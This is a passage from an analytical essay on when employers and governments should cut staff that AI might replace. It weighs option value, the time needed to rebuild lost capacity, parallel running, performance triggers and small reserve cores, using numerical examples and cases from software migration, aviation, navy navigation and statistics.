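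Old software is in some ways easier to rebuild, because the program itself records the rules. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested this on a shopping-centre management system that had been in use for more than 20 years. In April 2026 they asked an AI agent to rewrite 12 of its features in a modern language, with one attempt at each. The job took about an hour and cost $50.

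The agent correctly reproduced 70% of the 331 business rules and database operations. It got 92% right in the simple features and 47% in the complex ones. It was good at reproducing rules written explicitly in the old code but often missed those hidden in settings or screen forms. For example, the old system e-mailed managers about some purchase requests and held the requests until the managers approved them. The new version left out both steps.

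Alves and colleagues found these gaps because one of them maintains the old system and had listed its rules by hand. An organisation that had lost the last engineer who maintained its old system would have taken much longer to find them. Newer agents would probably do better than this one, and a programmer would normally correct a first attempt. *AgentModernize* (2026) reports that its AI system captured 92.3% of the business rules in a set of test cases but had more trouble writing working code.

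Someone still has to check that the new program behaves like the old one. Companies often have to run both for a time, and their test data tend to leave out rare cases, according to *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026). An employer that has already switched off the old system can't compare the two this way.

AI should shorten rebuilding most where the knowledge is already in documents or code. It can help beginners develop judgement if someone recorded how the experts behaved, though they will still need practice on real cases. It can do little about a hiring freeze or a parliament that won't restore a legal power. But if AI has become able to do the work since the staff left, the employer may not need to rebuild the old capacity.

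### Which capacities return soonest

The times in this table are rough, since each rests on only one case.

| Capacity | Time to restore | Example | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs whose holders have barely left | Weeks | The Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts in about a month | Very little |
| Routine work with short training | Months to two years | US weather balloon launches took about 19 months to recover on most of the mainland | Faster training |
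| Expert judgement | Five years or more | Radiologists need at least five years of training after medical school | Practice cases, and advice drawn from records |
| Specialised production with few outside experts | Eight years or more | Fogbank | Searches of old records, and better computer models |
| A public body that has lost political support | Decades, or never | Much of the Office of Technology Assessment's work resumed after about 24 years | Almost nothing |
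| Measurements that nobody took | Never | The US unemployment rate for October 2025 | An estimate |

Most offices need several of these at once, and the slowest determines when full service resumes. A tax office might rehire its clerks within months and have AI rewrite its manuals in a week. It could then process ordinary returns again, but its audits of large companies would probably be weaker until the new auditors had learned the work.

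## When to cut at once, wait or keep a reserve

The slower a capacity is to rebuild, the more an employer gains by finding out whether the AI works before making cuts. Option value is the value of waiting to learn more before making an irreversible choice. Economists developed the idea to decide when to build on unspoiled land, but it can also help an employer decide which units to cut at once, which to keep for another year, and which to reduce to a few people.

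### Option value

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). An owner who preserves a piece of land can still develop it next year, but can't get the old landscape back after developing it. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

Analysts had often replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and then made the choice that looked best. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this too. The method ignores what the owner will learn in the meantime, which is worth

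option value = E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

*K* is next year's benefit from keeping the land as it is, *D* is the benefit from developing it, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. In the first term, the owner learns the facts before picking the better option, while in the second the owner doesn't know them and picks the option with the higher average benefit. The first term can't be smaller, because an owner who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

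Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that is considering building a factory, but doesn't know whether prices will rise or fall, can gain by waiting to invest until it finds out. OECD guidance names three conditions for waiting to have this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If any of them is missing, an employer gains nothing from this kind of delay.

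### One unit over ten years

Suppose a unit costs €10 million a year and provides a service worth €30 million a year. An AI system that costs nothing might replace it. The employer thinks the AI is 80% likely to be reliable and will know for certain after a year. If the AI is unreliable, it is permanently worthless. Rebuilding the unit would then cost €60 million and take three years, during which nobody would provide the service. The example covers ten years and does not discount later costs.

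An employer that cuts now and turns out to be wrong loses the service for the first year (30) and for three years of rebuilding (90). It also pays for the rebuilding (60) and then runs the unit for the last six years (60):

30 + 90 + 60 + 60 = 240

The chance of this is 20%, so the expected cost of cutting now is 0.2 × 240 = 48. An employer that waits pays 10 for the first year and goes on paying for the other nine only if the AI fails:

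10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28

Keeping the capacity permanently costs 100, so waiting is the cheapest choice, even though the AI will probably work and the employer will probably wish it had cut sooner. The result changes if rebuilding is easy or the service isn't worth much.

| Case | Cut now | Wait a year | Never cut | Confidence needed to cut now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding costs 60 and takes three years | 48 | 28 | 100 | 93% |
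| Rebuilding is free and instant | 24 | 28 | 100 | 67% |
| The service is worth only 12 a year | 24 | 28 | 100 | 67% |

If rebuilding is free and instant and the AI fails, the employer loses one year of service and pays to run the unit for nine years, for a total cost of 120. Cutting now therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 120 = 24, which is less than the cost of waiting. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which restored 45 jobs in about a month, was close to this case. A tax office whose auditors need years of training is closer to the first case.

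The last column gives the probability *p* of a reliable AI at which cutting now and waiting cost the same. In the first case,

(1 − *p*) × 240 = 10 + (1 − *p*) × 90

so *p* is about 93%. With forecasts for AI that can do most jobs running from before 2030 to 2050 and beyond, nobody can be that confident about a whole occupation from forecasts alone. An employer could reach 93% for a narrow task after a good trial.

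If the service is worth only 12 a year, an employer whose AI fails wouldn't rebuild the unit, because doing without the service for ten years costs 120 and rebuilding would bring the total to 168. Cutting now again costs 24 (0.2 × 120). In this example the employer should cut at once any unit whose service is worth less than 14 a year, since 0.2 × 10 × 14 = 28. A government that needs quick savings can therefore look for them in low-value units. But it has to estimate their value fairly, because an evaluation office, for example, can look worthless for years when nobody knows which mistakes it has prevented.

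### When waiting is the mistake

The example assumes that the employer learns the truth after a year whatever it does. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption about land. Employers can learn some things about AI without using it, such as the results of public tests. But a tax office can learn how AI handles its own cases only by trying it on them.

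If a year passes without a trial, the employer faces the same gamble with nine years left. Cutting then has an expected cost of 46, or 56 including the 10 already spent on the first year. Cutting now has an expected cost of 48, so the delay itself costs 8. The information from a trial is worth 28, so the net gain from waiting is 20. Arrow and Fisher's measure of option value is 28 in this example and Dixit and Pindyck's is 20, although Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent.

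The trial doesn't have to be perfect. If it catches an unreliable AI with probability *q*, and the employer cuts whenever the AI passes, waiting costs

56 − 28*q*

which is less than 48 as long as the trial catches at least 29% of unreliable systems.

Staff can spoil a trial in the other direction. They know their jobs will go if the AI succeeds, and they may choose which files it gets and which errors to report. If a reliable AI fails the trial with probability *s*, and the employer then keeps the unit for good, waiting costs

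28 + 72*s*

and cutting now is better once *s* exceeds 28%. The employer can reduce this risk by having outsiders choose the cases and mark the results, and by offering staff other work if the AI passes.

Trials can also take longer than expected. Each extra year without a result adds 8 to the cost of waiting, and waiting loses its advantage after three and a half years. New Zealand's officials advised giving agencies perhaps two more years to reach the headcount target. On these numbers, the extra time is worthwhile only if agencies use it to test AI.

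If ministers are right that a firm date for job cuts pushes agencies to adopt AI, cutting now looks better. In the example, cutting now becomes cheaper than waiting only if the date raises the chance of success from 80% to more than 88%. An increase that large seems possible in an office that has ignored AI for years, though a deadline for the trial could have much the same effect.

The assumption that a bad AI stays bad is hard to defend in late 2026. If a better version is coming soon, an employer that cut too early can go without the service until it arrives instead of rebuilding. If the fault lasts *m* years, the expected cost is 6*m* for cutting now and 8 + 2*m* for waiting. These are equal at two years, so an employer that can count on a fix within two years should cut now.

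That may well describe some programming work, where AI has improved very quickly. A better model helps much less if the AI failed because the office's records were wrong or the law required a human decision. Two years without a service is also much worse for someone waiting for a disability benefit than for a manager waiting for an internal report.

### A model in which automation never reverses

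Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that an employer that has rightly switched to AI never goes back. In their model, an employer moves a task from a person to AI when

*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*

Here *C*′ and *C* are the costs of the AI and the person, *R*′ and *R* are their risks, and *λ* is the weight the employer gives to risk. The AI's risk includes errors, breaches of the law and damage to the employer's reputation.

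Banerjee and colleagues then assume that the person's cost and risk stay the same, that the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, and that switching costs are negligible. Once the AI is cheaper, the employer has no reason to return the task to that person. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since they imply that the AI will stay cheaper.

In this model, "irreversible" means that the employer could easily go back but never wants to, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's work it means that the owner can't go back. The model assumes negligible switching costs, which matches the example's case of free and instant rebuilding, where cutting now is also the better choice. It also treats the AI's risk as a known number, so the employer never discovers that its estimate was wrong. Banerjee and colleagues say that non-negligible switching costs, new rules or a rise in the AI's risk could undo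 the result.

Switching costs can also trap an employer whose AI works well. Suppose the supplier in the example begins to charge *x* a year after the unit has gone. The employer can pay this for ten years, or pay it for three years while it rebuilds the unit for 60 and then run the unit for seven years at 10:

10*x* = 3*x* + 60 + 70

Staying with the supplier costs the same as rebuilding the old unit when *x* is about 18.6. The supplier could therefore charge almost twice what the old unit cost before the employer would gain by rebuilding it. A rival supplier would keep the price lower, so an employer that cuts early should at least make sure it can change suppliers.

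### Running both systems

Running the AI alongside the existing unit is the most direct way to get the information that makes waiting worthwhile. The institution has to keep funding the unit during that period and spend time comparing the results.

How long it has to last depends on how rare the serious errors are. If AI handles *n* typical cases without one, a statistician can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about

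3 ÷ *n*

The AI must handle about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that its rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. A large benefits office could get through that many in a week. A tax office that audits 100 large companies a year would need 30 years, so it would also have to test the AI on old audits and keep its experts for longer.

The comparison is fairer if the people doing the work can't see the machine's answer. The US Navy set up a test like this on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship, though it was testing the old method rather than the new one. In February 2022 the crew sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California by celestial navigation, working out the ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who led the voyage, describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025).

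On earlier ocean crossings, the crew had plotted the ship's position by hand and compared it with GPS. For the test, they turned off the displays on the bridge but left GPS on in another room, where sailors were to warn the navigator if the ship strayed more than ten miles from its planned route. After the first day, the ship was five miles off. It then stayed within two miles, and the crew were plotting within one mile of the route by the time they reached San Diego.

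An office could use the same arrangement for AI. Staff and AI would decide each case separately, and a third person would compare the answers and step in only if a mistake was about to cause harm. The office would also learn how often its staff are wrong.

### Cuts that depend on results

A performance trigger is a result, agreed in advance, that the AI must achieve before the employer cuts the old capacity. Until then, the employer forgoes the savings from the cut.

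The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of flying airliners with a single pilot, either for the whole flight or only while cruising. The study could not show that this would be as safe as having two pilots. A lone pilot may fall ill or doze off, and has nobody to catch mistakes. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, regulatory work on the idea has effectively stopped, although the study left open the possibility that better cockpit technology could change this conclusion.

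"As safe as two pilots" is a sensible threshold because it compares the new arrangement with the old one. Offices sometimes demand that AI make no mistakes, a standard their own staff couldn't meet either. If caseworkers get 5% of decisions wrong and AI gets 3% wrong, with no worse consequences, the AI should pass.

The tacit-knowledge score from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues at Santander's AI lab is one of several tests in their method, which first requires a net benefit of at least 15%. The job must then pass the tacit-knowledge test and score below 0.70 on three other risks: weaker resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. In the lab's illustrative examples, AI takes over invoice entry, while people stay in charge of reviewing system designs and responding to incidents. Managers who coach staff get help from AI.

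The method also sets dates for looking again. It assumes that each risk changes by a fixed amount every year. A job with a regulatory risk of 0.62, rising by 0.05 a year, would reach

0.62 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.77

after three years. The employer could automate it now but would have to reconsider by then. In the other direction, the method assumes that the risk to resilience falls by only 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. Incident response, at 0.82, would still score 0.72 after five years and stay with people. Given how fast AI has improved, that rate looks too slow.

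The lab's method gives little weight to the cost of reversing a mistake. The cost of restoring human oversight, capped at €500,000, makes up a fifth of the regulatory score. The score for lost tacit knowledge accounts for jobs that take years to learn. But in the worked example, an employer needed 93% confidence to justify a cut after counting the cost and time of rebuilding, compared with 67% before, so employers should estimate that cost and time separately. The lab is comparing its method with past decisions but has no results yet.

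### A small core that keeps practising

Parallel running ends once the AI has proved reliable. But if the AI could still fail later, for example in a cyberattack, the employer may want to keep a small core of people who can do the work and teach others to do it.

The core has to be large enough to rebuild the full staff reasonably quickly. Suppose an office once had 100 experts, each remaining expert can train one beginner at a time, and newly trained staff can teach the next group. If each round of training takes three years, a core of 25 gets back to 100 in six years, while a core of ten needs twelve. A very small core therefore saves money but provides little protection.

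Airline pilots maintain their ability to fly by hand, even though automation normally makes it unnecessary. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, says each pilot should be "fully capable" of flying by hand and advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on normal flights. In a safety alert, FAA (2022) also asked airlines to cover hand flying in their policies, training and pilot checks. EASA, the European regulator, also wants a balance between automation and hand-flying practice. None of this guidance is binding.

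Practice has to cover the skills that fade. In a NASA-led study, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation (reported in Werfelman, 2015). Even those who rarely practised still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments well, but the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

Other research is less reassuring about flying by hand. A study quoted in a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found that first officers on the long-haul Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the smaller A320, who usually make more landings. Sixteen pilots are too few to settle the matter. But the NASA result suggests that office staff should practise deciding cases, because they may remember how to fill in the forms without practice.

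Pilots don't always get the practice the guidance recommends. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* blames restrictive airline policies, too much reliance on simulators, and pilots' fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag a mistake. A caseworker whose manager counts every slow decision would have a similar reason to let AI do the work.

The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation suggests that a lapsed skill is hard to restore. The Naval Academy ended its full course in 1998 and brought the subject back in 2015. The Navy had also stopped teaching it to the fleet by 2006 and resumed training ships' navigators only in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015).

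When the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, it still had its sextants, which measure the height of a star above the horizon. It also got teaching materials from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. A government could deliberately create a similar reserve by paying one office to keep a skill that several might need.

Students at the U.S. Naval Academy at first got three hours of celestial navigation theory and did not learn to use a sextant, Ocean Navigator reported. Officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School got 26 hours, including practice. The Navy also added celestial navigation to its manual of officers' core skills to make sure the teaching would last.

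Since 2015, Navy rules have required each ship to do a day's work of celestial navigation every day. O'Donnell and Chlaupek report that O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted it was the first thing they dropped when they had too much paperwork. The Coast Guard has a similar problem. According to a critical article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most Coast Guard sextants are handled more for annual inventories than by officers on watch.

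Real practice takes a lot of time. During the Essex's five-day voyage, O'Donnell and Chlaupek each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. The calculations alone took three to four hours a day, though software that works without GPS could have done them. By 2026 the Navy had lengthened its navigators' course from five weeks to seven and required ships to practise whenever they crossed open ocean, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). O'Donnell, who supervises the course, says the training also helps officers notice when an electronic display "doesn't look right". A core of practising caseworkers could likewise help an office check its AI.

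Before paying for a reserve, an employer should work out which losses it would prevent. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised ships and ports to prepare for losing satellite navigation, because jamming and false signals have become more common. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) cites a government estimate that a seven-day outage would cost the country's maritime industry £1.5 billion. If the chance of such an outage were 1% a year, the expected loss would be

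0.01 × £1.5 billion = £15 million a year

This could justify spending several million pounds a year on a reserve, but most of the money should go to the ports rather than to navigators who can use a sextant. Port operations would account for £1.31 billion of the loss and shipping for only £183 million. Celestial navigation is accurate to about a mile and a half, so it can't guide a ship to its berth or keep track of containers.

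### Overlapping data series

An agency that replaces a set of measurements with AI can use an overlap to connect the old figures to the new ones, as a weather station does with two thermometers. The longer it pays for both methods, the more exactly it knows the average difference between them. If that difference varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a year of overlap gives the average to within about

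2 × 0.2 ÷ √12 ≈ 0.12 points

and three years to within about 0.07. Tripling the length and the cost therefore removes less than half of the remaining uncertainty.

An overlap between old and new methods can also mislead. Before the US government introduced a new questionnaire for its monthly household survey in 1994, it tested it on a separate sample of about 12,000 households for a year and a half. Unemployment in that sample was about half a percentage point higher than in the official survey, and the new questions seemed to be the reason.

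When the official survey adopted the new questionnaire, the government switched the separate sample to the old one for several months. Anne Polivka and Stephen Miller of the Bureau of Labor Statistics used both periods to estimate the effect of the new questions and found that they had hardly changed the overall unemployment rate. Most of the gap between the two surveys' rates came from other differences between the surveys. An agency that replaces a survey with AI could avoid mistaking such differences for the effect of the new method by using both methods on the same people.

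### Savings that wait for the result

A budget can make a trial pointless if it counts the savings too soon. Suppose the employer in the example waits a year, but the finance ministry has already given away the unit's funding from the second year on. If the AI fails, the employer can neither keep the unit nor rebuild it and loses the service for nine years:

10 + 0.2 × 9 × 30 = 64

This is worse than cutting now and keeping money to rebuild. The people running the trial would also be under pressure to pass the AI, because if it failed, they would be left with a service they couldn't pay for.

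The ministry can expect to save 9 × 10 × 0.8 = 72 over the ten years, not 100. It could hold the unit's money in a central fund, return it to the unit if the AI fails, and count the saving only if the AI passes. This is harder for ministers than for accountants, because ministers often want to announce savings before an election. New Zealand's 2026 Budget instead reduces most agencies' funding on fixed dates.

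### Reserves that become permanent

People who have tried to close a public office may object that a temporary reserve tends to become permanent. Its staff have an incentive to say that the country still needs them. An official who closes it gets blamed if the AI later fails but gets no credit if the AI keeps working. Even after the AI has worked well for five years, the reserve's defenders can argue that it might still fail.

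The objection is serious because a reserve can cost more than the mistake it guards against. Suppose the employer in the example cuts now but keeps a core that costs 2 a year. With the core's help, rebuilding takes one year and costs 20. If the AI fails, the employer loses two years of service (60), pays for rebuilding (20) and two years of the core (4), and then runs the full unit for eight years (80). The total is 164.

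If the core closes as soon as the AI has proved reliable, the expected cost is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 164 = 34.4

If it stays for all ten years, the cost is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 164 = 48.8

Cutting without keeping a core costs 48. A core that closes on time costs much less, while a permanent one costs slightly more. Waiting a year with the full unit is still the best choice, at 28, but an employer that can't do that could use a temporary core instead.

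An end date answers much of the objection if funding stops then unless an outsider shows that the core is still needed. The annual review that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recommend for jobs that stay with people is weaker, because the job continues if nobody objects. The date should also depend on evidence, such as 3,000 cases without a serious error. Otherwise, a core might close just before the first difficult year.

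End dates don't always work. Colorado passed a law in 1976 under which public agencies would close after a set period unless the legislature renewed them, and dozens of other American states followed. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies they reviewed. Some probably deserved it, but an end date saves little once renewal becomes routine.

Some reserves have no natural end, because a navy can never rule out satellite jamming and a benefits office can never rule out a cyberattack. The employer can make the core do the whole job for a few days every year or two, as the Essex's crew did, instead of setting a closing date. If the core fails, the employer should either give it the time and money to practise or close it, since it is costing money without protecting anyone.
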